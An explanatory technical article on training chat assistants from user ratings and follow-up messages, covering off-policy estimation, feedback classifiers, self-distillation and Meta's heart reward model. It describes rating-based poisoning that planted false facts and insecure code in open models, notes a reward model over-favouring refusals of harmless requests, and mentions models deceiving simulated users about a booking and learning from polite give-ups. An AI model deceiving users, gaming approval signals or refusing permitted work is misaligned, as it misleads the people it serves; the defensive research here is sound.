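Suppose the old model gives a warm reply 90% of the time and a blunt one 10% of the time. Users like 60% of the warm replies and 80% of the blunt ones, and everyone rates. The new model would give each kind half the time. From 1,000 logged replies, the estimate is:

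| Kind of reply | Logged | Liked | Weight | Weighted likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 900 | 540 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 300 |
| Blunt | 100 | 80 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 400 |

The total is 700 weighted likes in 1,000 replies, which gives the correct estimate that users would like 70% of the new model's replies, compared with 62% of the old model's.

However, the 100 blunt replies supply 57% of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on a tenth of the data. The estimate's 95% margin of error is about eight points either way. About 125 ratings of the new model's own replies would give an equally precise estimate.

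The number of blunt replies also varies by chance. If the old model happened to give 120 instead of 100, with the same approval rates, the estimate would rise to 77%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n brings it back to 71%. This *self-normalised* estimate usually varies less but adds a small bias. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) argues for subtracting a correction instead, which also reduces the variance without adding bias.

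In a real log, both corrections apply, so the two probabilities are multiplied. If the old model gives a blunt reply 10% of the time and users rate 2% of those replies, the probability that a reply is both blunt and rated is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. If the new model is blunt half the time, each rating of a blunt reply gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.002 = 250 when estimating the new model's average rating.

Swaminathan and Joachims point out that the scale of the reward matters too. If a team scores a thumbs-up as 0 and a thumbs-down as −1, then trains a model to maximise the estimate, the model can reach the best possible score, 0, by assigning zero probability to every logged response. If a thumbs-up is 1 and a thumbs-down is 0, the same model still scores 0, but that is now the worst possible score.

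### Clipping and doubly robust estimates

Large weights cause most of the variance, so one remedy is to *clip* them by reducing any weight above a maximum M to M. With M = 2, each blunt reply in the example counts twice instead of five times. The margin of error shrinks from eight points to about three, but the estimate falls to 46%, so the team would reject a model that is really eight points better than the old one. When rewards are 0 or 1, clipping always lowers the estimate, and it lowers it most for models that differ most from the old one.

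Swaminathan and Joachims penalise uncertainty. Their method subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each model's clipped estimate and picks the model with the best result, so a new model that departs from the log needs a much better estimate to be chosen. This protects against a lucky result from a few heavily weighted ratings, but it also favours models that resemble the one that produced the log.

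A *doubly robust* estimate combines the weights with a reward model. The reward model predicts how users would rate the new model's replies, and the logged ratings then correct its errors:

V(π) = (1/n) · Σ [ r̂(xᵢ, π) + (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, yᵢ)) · π(yᵢ|xᵢ) / pᵢ ]

Here r̂(xᵢ, yᵢ) is the predicted rating of the logged reply, and r̂(xᵢ, π) is the average predicted rating of the replies the new model would give. Suppose the reward model correctly predicts that users like 60% of warm replies, but predicts that they like 70% of blunt ones when they actually like 80%. On its own, the reward model would give the new model an estimate of (60% + 70%) / 2 = 65%. In the log, users liked ten more blunt replies than predicted. Each of those ten counts five times, which adds 50 / 1,000, or five percentage points, and brings the estimate to 70%.

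*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) showed that the doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the reward model or the logged probabilities are right. Suppose the log wrongly records the probability of a blunt reply as 20% and of a warm one as 80%. The plain inverse propensity estimate falls to 54%, but a doubly robust estimate with an accurate reward model stays at 70%. If the flawed reward model is used with these wrong probabilities, the doubly robust estimate is 67.5%. Its bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it is small when both are small.

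The doubly robust estimate also varies less, because the weights multiply only the reward model's mistakes. In the example, its margin of error is about four points, half that of the plain estimate. However, the team has to train a reward model, ideally on separate data. If the reward model is poor and the weights are very large, the estimate can still be far off.

### Why long replies break the method

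The example has only two possible replies, but a language model chooses from an enormous number. The weight of a whole reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new model gives each token of a 200-token reply 5% more probability than the old one, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it gives each token 5% less, the weight is about 1 in 28,000. A few replies can therefore determine the whole estimate. *VESPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for such data, notes that the variance grows exponentially with the length of the reply.

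Measured ratios are often far worse. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compared a model's answers to competition mathematics problems before and after it received written feedback. The natural logarithm of the ratio for a whole answer averaged 142, which corresponds to a weight of more than 10⁶¹. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) found ratios that spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude in tests on agents, which take many steps to complete a task. Some doubly robust estimates of an agent's performance were around 6 × 10²⁰.

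Smoothing the weights doesn't solve the problem. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to rank five model set-ups from logged replies to nearly 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. They treated GPT-5's scores as correct. At first, a few replies carried almost all the weight, so the log was only as informative as a sample less than 1% of its size. Smoothing the weights raised that figure above 80%, but the estimates still put only 47% of pairs of set-ups in the right order, about the same as chance.

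The reason was poor coverage. Depending on the set-up, only 19% to 49% of the logged replies resembled what the new model would typically write, and reweighting can't create ratings for replies that nobody has seen. The probabilities were also unreliable, because the researchers had computed them afterwards from the text. For a copy of the logging model, every weight should have been 1, but the reweighted log gave only as much information as a log 26% of its size. This is another reason to store each reply's probability when the model writes it.

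The successful approach was to have each model write new replies and score them with a judge model whose scores were adjusted to match a small set of trusted labels. This put 94% of pairs in the right order, and adding the logged replies through a doubly robust estimate made no improvement. Developers of assistants can do much the same with a reward model trained on user ratings, but they have to check it on each new model's replies. Landesberg and Narayan's adjusted judge badly overrated a deliberately unhelpful model, which they discovered by collecting trusted labels on that model's replies.

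Some teams weight a smaller choice, such as which prompt to use, instead of the whole reply. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) leaves the language model unchanged and uses logged feedback to learn which of several prompts to give it for each user. If an assistant picks at random between a "be warm" and a "be blunt" instruction, with at least a 10% chance of each, no weight can exceed 10, however long the replies are. The team learns which instruction users prefer but much less about individual replies.

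Others accept some bias. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates a system that picks puzzles for players on Chess.com. It weights each step by its own ratio, kept between 0.1 and 10, instead of multiplying the ratios over a sequence of 256 puzzles. Training methods for language models often weight tokens in a similar way, and *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) points out that this makes the updates biased. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) uses one ratio for the whole reply, adjusts it for length and then clips it. With the length adjustment, 200 tokens at 1.05 each give a ratio of 1.05 instead of about 17,000.

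These methods work when the data is only slightly old. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems, using answers up to 32 updates old. With clipped ratios, the model solved 52% to 54% of the test problems, about the same as with fresh data. Ignoring the age of the data gave 48% or 49%, and unclipped ratios gave 46% to 48%, so in one of the two pairs of runs the unclipped correction was worse than no correction. But 32 small updates is a much shorter gap than that between two releases of an assistant, and a computer could check each answer. Cursor largely avoids the problem by collecting fresh ratings for each update.

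### Raters who mean to mislead

The discussion so far has assumed that ratings are honest, but a user who wants to change the model can leave false ones. Because ratings are sparse, each one has more influence. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial".

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a single user can plant false information in a model using only prompts and ratings. They simulated this on open models with 7 billion parameters. When 200 of 2,000 ratings were malicious, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal on up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 81%. The model also learned to write code with a known security flaw, which appeared in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. Its score on a general knowledge test barely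 changed, so a routine capability check would have missed the damage.

The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the malicious ratings all push the same way, while ordinary ratings are mostly about other things and don't cancel them. A company therefore can't rely on a large log for protection.

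The effect was weaker outside multiple-choice tests. In answers to open questions, the false facts appeared only with many more malicious ratings. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious, the false facts appeared in only 16% of answers. The model also learned much less of the false information under a second training method. The study shows that ratings can change what a model states as fact, as well as its tone. It didn't test a commercial assistant, whose developer may filter ratings before training.

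Inverse propensity weights can make such attacks more effective. In the warm and blunt example, a rating on a blunt reply counts nine times as much as one on a warm reply, so an attacker gains most by rating rare replies. Clipping the weights limits this advantage, which is a reason to clip even when the variance is tolerable.

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings from one account can enter the training data. If the limit is five, 200 malicious ratings require 40 accounts. Such limits offer less protection when accounts are easy to open. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that, without defences, about a thousand votes could change the order of models on Chatbot Arena. The researchers worked with the site's developers on protections including logins, bot checks, limits on how fast one user can vote, and detection of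 malicious users. The developers knew of no actual attempt to manipulate the rankings.

Another defence is to require agreement between independent users. On a public leaderboard, thousands of people vote on the same models, but an assistant's reply usually has one reader, so the developer has to group similar questions and check whether the ratings in each group come from many unrelated accounts. For example, a claim about an obscure animal shouldn't change the model if only one account has ever praised it, however many times it did so.

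Developers can also look for unusual behaviour across all of a user's ratings. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this at Meta on a classifier trained on users' labels of which messages were safe. Half the users were simulated trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The method trained a model on part of the data, used it to predict the remaining labels, and counted how often each user disagreed with the predictions. It dropped users who disagreed too often, then removed suspicious labels from the remaining users.

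With no defence, the classifier was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 4% when all users were honest. Checking each label separately reduced the error to 19%, and checking users as well reduced it to 12%. With only honest users, the combined method raised the error from 4% to 5%. Shuster and colleagues planned to filter BlenderBot 3's data by user for this reason. But the method raised the error from 21% with no defence to 28% when trolls sent only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe, probably because the model used for checking had learned from the same false labels.

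Such checks also penalise honest people who disagree with the majority. If most users enjoy model B's flattery, the few who mark it down will look like trolls, and deleting their ratings would make the log even more favourable to B. A team can reduce this risk by having annotators review suspicious ratings before discarding them.

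## Reading feedback in users' replies

Someone who dislikes a reply may ignore the rating buttons and write back "no, shorter". Developers can use a classifier to label such messages as approval, complaint or neither, then train on the labels much as they would on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Or they can use the text itself to guide the update, so that "no, shorter" makes short answers more likely. Using the text preserves what the user asked for, which a label discards, but one person's wish about one reply can then affect the answers everyone gets.

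### Finding the feedback

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted feedback into five kinds. A user may repeat or rephrase the request, say that the reply was wrong and how to fix it, say only that it was wrong, ask for something the reply should have included, or express approval. One of the researchers labelled conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of a million chats with 25 models. Of 223 usable conversations, 77 contained feedback. These included 101 cases of feedback, only 9 of which expressed approval.

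To process the whole log, the team described the five kinds of feedback to a language model and asked it to copy out any matching words. The model found 58 of the 101 hand-labelled cases and flagged 76 other passages, though some of those were debatable. It never confused approval with complaint. It extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback from 334,319 conversations, with about 15 complaints for every approval.

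Two other projects used WildChat, a log of conversations that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT models. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to check each message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. GPT-4 found at least one of these signs in 12.8% of 148,715 conversations. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classified 10,000 follow-up messages and found complaints in 17%, approval in 1% and neither in 82%.

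These yields differ partly because the papers define feedback differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a request for missing detail as a mild complaint, while Peng and colleagues count a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement and so as approval. If someone replies to the rug advice with "how hot should the iron be?", the reply might count as a complaint under the first scheme and as approval under the second.

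How often users give feedback also depends on how far a conversation has gone. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from the two logs. In the LMSYS chats, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, compared with 24 of 25 from the fifth message on. In WildChat, feedback was common from the start, appearing in 30 of 34 second messages. The LMSYS shares are too high to be typical, because the conversations came from the set that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found to contain feedback. The increase is still plausible, since people who got what they wanted have less reason to write a fifth message. A log of follow-ups therefore holds much more evidence about conversations that went badly than about those that ended after one good answer.

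A classifier did much worse at labelling every message than at labelling selected ones. With an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained feedback. These errors matter less when a team only wants to compare two versions, as Cursor does with its measure of dissatisfied follow-ups, provided the classifier makes the same errors on both.

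Even correctly labelled approval can be a bad guide. Liu and colleagues found that in both logs, requests were slightly more toxic than average when users praised the model's response. Some users were praising the model for answering a request it should have refused.

### From labels to a reward model

Peng and colleagues sorted users' replies into five levels: rejection, correction, unclear, engagement and satisfaction. They told the classifier to choose "unclear" unless it had strong evidence for another level, and later discarded most of the unclear replies. They kept about 12,000 that came within two turns of an approving reply on the same topic, and counted them as approval. This left 186,000 labelled replies.

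The reward model learned to estimate three probabilities for each reply: that its label is above level 1 (rejection), above level 2 (correction) and above level 3 (engagement). The score is

R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.6 out of 4. The levels are ordered, but this method doesn't assume they are equally spaced. For the same amount of data, reward models did better when the labels came from ten times as many users.

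Users often complain when an assistant rightly refuses a harmful request. The team found and relabelled 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data, and this had a surprisingly large effect. A reward model scored the refusal above a harmful answer in only 28.5% of test cases without the correction, and in 90.4% with it. The correction was worth making, but it also made the reward model favour refusals too much. On harmless requests in the same test, the share of cases in which it scored the helpful answer higher fell from 97% to 72%.

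The team then used a reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. For each prompt, the model wrote eight replies, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. Its average over six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6. When the team instead used replies the model had written before training began, the average reached only 58.6, so most of the gain came from using on-policy replies, which the model writes as it trains.

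### When the content of a complaint helps

A complaint such as "no, shorter" shows how a reply should change, so another model can write a better one. For each complaint, Shi and colleagues used the conversation before the criticised reply as the prompt, and usually used that reply as the worse one in a pair. GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted, then wrote the better reply to fit the summary, with an added instruction to keep it safe. This produced 20,281 pairs.

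Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the complaint improves the new replies. They had GPT-4o-mini answer requests that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or after seeing the original reply and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations with the new replies. These are the results with WildChat data:

| Replies used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
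|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written after seeing the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Seeing the complaint helped on MT-Bench, where questions are short (about 92 tokens on average), but hurt on WildBench, where they are more complex and average 499 tokens. With LMSYS data, it helped Vicuna on MT-Bench, made almost no difference to Mistral there, and again hurt both models on WildBench.

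Liu and colleagues suggest that targeted corrections may help only with easier tasks. They also suggest that the long questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the instructions less closely. A separate comparison supports this second explanation. A reward model preferred the WildChat replies written with the complaint to those written from scratch only 9% of the time when it judged them against the original request alone, but 44% of the time when it was also given the complaint. A reply that satisfies someone who has just asked for fewer details may leave out what the next person needs.

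Training on the approval and complaint labels alone did worse. Vicuna's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 with WildChat labels and to 21.3 with LMSYS labels. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the other models learned from a stronger model's writing. But the drop in Vicuna's score does show that using labels from follow-ups directly can make a model worse.

### Learning from hindsight

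A model can often correct its own reply once the user has complained. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this ability to train the model to reply better without needing a complaint. They call the method self-distillation, because the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the complaint.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only."

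The training program puts the objection into the original prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. It doesn't ask for a new answer. It goes through the old one token by token and computes how probable the model finds each token with and without the objection. The training signal for token i is

Aᵢ = ln[ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

Here x is the conversation up to the reply, o is the user's next message, yᵢ is the token and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the tokens before it. Suppose the model gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 without the objection in its context and 0.03 with it. The signal is ln(0.03/0.6), or about −3, and training makes the comma less likely. If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 0.80 to 0.88, its signal is about +0.1, and training makes it slightly more likely. The update changes how the model responds without the objection in its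 context, so the next user who asks for YES or NO is more likely to get one word.

This singles out the unwanted words much more precisely than a thumbs-down, which counts equally against the correct "YES" and the unwanted words after it. It also needs no classifier or reward model. If the next message is unrelated, such as an arithmetic question, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model hardly changes.

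The team trained four small models on about 50,000 exchanges from the WildFeedback conversations. For Qwen3-8B, they repeated the training on the same number of conversations picked at random from WildChat.

| Test | Before training | WildFeedback chats | Random WildChat chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
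| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and smaller without the filtering. They don't come from imitating the logged replies, because ordinary training on those replies cut the AlpacaEval score of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, from 37.9 to 18.9. Self-distillation instead raised the AlpacaEval score to 46.1, but lowered the model's maths and coding score from 9.0 to 7.8. Kleine Buening and colleagues think the method works best when a model can reliably interpret what users write.

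The logged replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the data was off-policy. The log didn't include the probabilities needed to correct for this, and the team accepted the resulting bias.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. When the team reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

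That speed is also a risk. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. Honest mistakes could also do harm. If a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, and the model tends to give in, the hindsight version will favour the wrong answer. Training would then teach the model to give that answer before anyone objects.

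### Deciding which changes apply to everyone

Suppose a user asks how to get wax out of a wool rug, gets advice for cotton, and replies, "It's wool! And put it in a numbered list. Also, what should I cook tonight?" The next version of the assistant should take the material into account, but it shouldn't start numbering every answer. The question about dinner gives no feedback on the rug advice.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divides users' follow-ups into components and sorts these into three types. A component is a "Fix" if every valid answer to the original request would have to satisfy it, a "Spec" if it is an optional refinement, and "Null" if it gives no reliable direction for improvement. Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the components in feedback from real users as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. By this count, only the fixes, about a fifth of the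 components, supported a change to the model's general behaviour.

The team trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an unchanged model. One was trained on the fixes by self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The other was trained on the optional refinements to decide when to leave a finished reply alone and when to suggest a change. Its only input is the request and the reply, so it has to predict from them whether a numbered list would help.

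On MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated feedback, this approach raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation on whole follow-ups reached 49.6. On a second model, Ministral3-14B, using the same adapter for fixes and refinements lowered the average from 53.2 to 51.1. The second adapter also needed training examples in which the right choice was to change nothing. Without them, the score for following instructions fell from 69.7 to 57.6.

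The gains were smaller with real users' feedback. Ministral3-14B improved by about 4 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, and didn't improve on MMLU-Pro. A likely reason, according to Li and colleagues, is that real users give usable feedback less often. They rated feedback as fully usable if it was relevant to the reply, identified a problem, and was specific and actionable. Simulated users gave such feedback on 97% of tasks and real users on 50%, or 97% and 54% when the team compared similar kinds of task. Methods tested only on simulated users may therefore look better than they are.

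### Nightly learning over 127 simulated lives

Most of these experiments trained a model once and then tested it. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examined what happens when a model keeps learning from its own work. Each of the 127 runs, which Kongsilp calls "lives", lasted between 14 days and a year. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained on them overnight. The runs used Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone.

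Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model had to find and buy a product that matched a request, and its score on 50 separate test tasks ran from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, five lives with each kind of judge gave these averages after 14 days (one of the self-judged lives crashed):

| Who decided what to learn from | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The shop's own record of the outcome | 63 |
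| The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model, reviewing its own attempt | 27 |
| The model, after also seeing the user's words | 23 |
| Nobody (no learning) | 14 |

Learning from the shop's record gives an upper limit, since a deployed assistant wouldn't usually have that record. Models that judged themselves learned quickly at first, averaging 55 on day 7, and then declined. Showing them the user's words didn't help. Over a year, these models fell to an average of 5, while one that learned from the true outcomes finished at 61. Changing the design of the adapter didn't stop the decline.

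Kongsilp then tried a separate small model that read the user's reaction and either accepted the attempt, rejected it or abstained. This model stayed fixed during each life. Its first version was trained on Peng and colleagues' labels, and the simulated users in this experiment reacted plainly to the outcome. Four of the five lives reached scores between 34 and 59.

#### Polite give-ups

The next experiment used more realistic users, who might complain, reply vaguely or politely give up. It also used a new reader, trained on the judgments of a larger model. In one case the assistant had bought nothing, and the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this reply the top score, with 92% confidence.

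Three of the five lives each learned from one to three polite give-ups on the first night. Their scores then fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57, close to the upper limit of 62.

This can happen easily. Before training, the model failed to buy anything on about 80% of tasks, or 24 of the 30 in a day. The simulated users were set to give up after about half of these failures, or about 12 times a day. In a later check, the reader mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success. At that rate, the model would learn from about two give-ups on its first night, when it had few good attempts to learn from. Training on them taught it to stop without buying, which led to more give-ups the next day.

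Kongsilp's third reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and scored it only if it was. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, reluctant acceptance and silence didn't count as clear verdicts. This check cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints read as success from 15.8% to 1.0%, but it also cut the share of plain acceptances recognised from 70% to 59%.

With this reader, four of five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, when the upper limit was 63. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, no better than models that judged themselves. At most 10% of their lessons were failures, but they had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the models that learned from true outcomes. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but models in an earlier experiment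 had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. To settle the question, Kongsilp suggests limiting a model to two lessons a day, chosen using the true outcomes.

#### Thanks for a task the assistant didn't do

The shoppers in WebShop knew what the assistant had bought. The last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customer and saw only the conversation, not the database that recorded whether the assistant had changed a booking or an order correctly.

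One customer asked the assistant to cancel all their upcoming flights. It didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed. The reader correctly took this as approval, so the assistant learned from a failed conversation. Overall, 80% of the conversations the reader accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate on the test tasks fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. On airline tasks, which it had practised, the rate fell from 25% to 2%.

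Interpreting the replies more accurately wouldn't have helped, because the customers' thanks were sincere. The problem could be worse if the model learned to mislead customers, as in experiments where models deceived simulated users about a booking.

Even when the larger model learned from the true outcomes, so that every lesson was correct, its overall success rate fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often during practice. Its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it never practised.

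#### How far the results reach

Across the 97 two-week WebShop lives that learned at least once, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Excluding the lives that learned from true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61. Part of this relationship is circular, because a model that has collapsed can only produce more failures to learn from.

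The first night gives stronger evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used a reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended at 0 to 3. None of the other 13 collapsed.

All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shoppers. The third reader's instructions included an example almost identical to the give-up that the second had misread. The models were also tiny, and in WebShop they mostly learned to complete a purchase and didn't get better at choosing products.

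One misread message wouldn't make a large assistant that learns from millions of people collapse. But politeness causes systematic misreadings, which more data wouldn't remove. A larger reader might not solve the problem either. The 32-billion-parameter model that trained Kongsilp's readers still mistook half of the politely unhappy reactions and half of the sarcastic ones for approval.

### Rules for using a follow-up

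Kongsilp's results support two practical rules. A classifier should abstain when a reaction is unclear, and developers shouldn't treat approval as evidence of an outcome the user couldn't see. A log can follow both rules if it records what the user could check as well as what they said:

| Follow-up | What the user could check | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| "Perfect, the wax is gone" | The result | Success |
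| "Perfect, I'll try that tonight" | Only the advice | Approval of the reply, outcome unknown |
| "Thanks anyway" | Perhaps the result | No clear verdict |
| "No, shorter" | The length | A complaint about length, not accuracy |
| "Great, that's all I needed", after a request to cancel a flight | Only what the assistant said | Approval of the conversation; look up the booking |

Discarding replies that lack a clear verdict shrinks the training data and can also bias it. If polite people give fewer clear verdicts than blunt people, a model trained only on clear verdicts will learn mostly from blunt people. Annotators can check for this in a random sample of the discarded replies.

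If a system keeps its own record of the result, as an airline does, developers can use that record instead of the customer's thanks. Kongsilp also suggests learning from what users do later, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking. These signals arrive late and have their own biases, but people don't return items out of politeness, as they might thank an assistant.

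## Training on binary ratings: Meta's heart reactions

A heart or a thumbs-up doesn't show what the user liked, whereas a written complaint usually gives some idea of what went wrong. Han and colleagues' study of the Meta AI chatbot is the fullest public account of training a deployed assistant on such a signal. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, used it to train new versions of the assistant, and tested these on users. The new versions received more hearts, but they also said goodbye before some users had finished talking.

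### Choosing the heart

Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was frequent enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes".

To check the link with satisfaction, they ran a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with several factors. The outcome was whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the assistant. The regression controlled for other first-day behaviour, such as how many prompts the user sent.

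| First-day signal, if 10 percentage points higher | Odds of staying multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Share of hearts | 1.08 |
| Share of thumbs-up | 1.05 |
| Share of thumbs-down | 0.93 |

The odds are the probability of staying divided by the probability of leaving. If 30% of new users normally stay, the odds are 0.43. Multiplying them by 1.08 gives 0.46, or a 31.6% chance of staying.

Hearts appear on only about 0.1% of replies, so a difference of ten percentage points is very large. The version of the assistant that later earned the most hearts raised this share to only about 0.128%. If the regression measured hearts per reply, and if hearts caused people to stay, that increase would multiply the odds of a user staying by about 1.0002. Although the regression gave Meta a reason to prefer hearts to thumbs-up, it didn't justify expecting more hearts to noticeably improve retention.

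The correlation also doesn't show that hearts, or the replies that get them, make people stay. Someone who wants a chatty companion may send hearts and keep coming back regardless of what the assistant writes. Even a proven effect on retention wouldn't show that users benefit. A person who gets a correct answer about a tax form may not need the assistant again for months, while a lonely person may return every night to an assistant that isn't helping them.

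### Predicting a heart

The reward model, called P[Love], estimates the probability of a heart from a reply and up to ten turns of the conversation before it. Han and colleagues trained it on a million examples. A random million would have included only about 1,000 hearts, so they *upsampled* hearts, raising their share to 10%.

The training minimised the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[s · ln p + (1 − s) · ln(1 − p)]

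Here p is the predicted probability, and s is 1 if the reply got a heart and 0 if it didn't. For a reply that got a heart, a prediction of 20% gives a loss of 1.61 and a prediction of 2% gives 3.91. For one that didn't, the losses are 0.22 and 0.02. The average loss is lowest when the predictions match how often hearts occur in the training data. Because of the upsampling, these predictions are far too high for real traffic, where an output of 10% corresponds to a chance of about 0.1%. They still work for choosing the better of two replies, since the order stays the same.

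A label of 0 means only that the user didn't send a heart. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) also warns that this isn't the same as dislike. The labels correctly record who sent a heart, so the ambiguity doesn't matter for forecasting hearts. It becomes a problem when developers use the forecast to measure quality, because a reply that fixes a spreadsheet and one that breaks it may both have almost no chance of a heart.

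The team tested P[Love] on 5,000 later conversations. It scored a reply that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time. But the two replies usually came from different conversations, so the reward model could do well just by recognising the kinds of chat in which people send hearts. Training an assistant requires it to compare replies to the same prompt.

Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn from single ratings, using a public dataset of paired replies. They randomly discarded one reply from each pair and labelled the other as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs. In this test, about half the remaining replies to any kind of prompt were accepted, so the prompt didn't help predict the label. Real ratings are harder to learn from because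 the prompt is a strong clue to the rating. Nie and colleagues, working on Meta's characters, found that their own predictors could rely on signs of a romantic role-play or an image request instead of the quality of the reply.

P[Love] also scored some valid refusals too low, because users seldom send hearts to an assistant that has just refused them. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the team kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Some factual answers did receive hearts, but users only had to believe an answer was correct to send one. The team concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

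P[Love] did, however, predict hearts well. The team used it to score replies to the same 10,000 prompts from ten versions of the assistant not trained directly to earn hearts, then compared each version's average score with how often users gave it hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using P[Love] to help decide which versions to release, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

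Such forecasts may be less accurate for a model that developers have trained to score well on them. *From Prompting to Alignment* (2025) describes a similar predictor for clicks on the questions that Baidu's search assistant suggests. The predictor's forecasts were close to the live results for a model whose click rate was near the original's, but were much less accurate for models with far higher click rates.

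### Mixing three rewards

Han and colleagues combined P[Love] with two reward models trained on annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The simplest way to combine rewards is to add them up for each reply:

R = w₁ · helpfulness + w₂ · safety + w₃ · hearts

The weights mean little unless the rewards have similar scales. Meta's baseline model had an average helpfulness score of 1.53 and an average P[Love] score of 0.022. If a developer added these raw scores with equal weights, the heart reward would have almost no influence.

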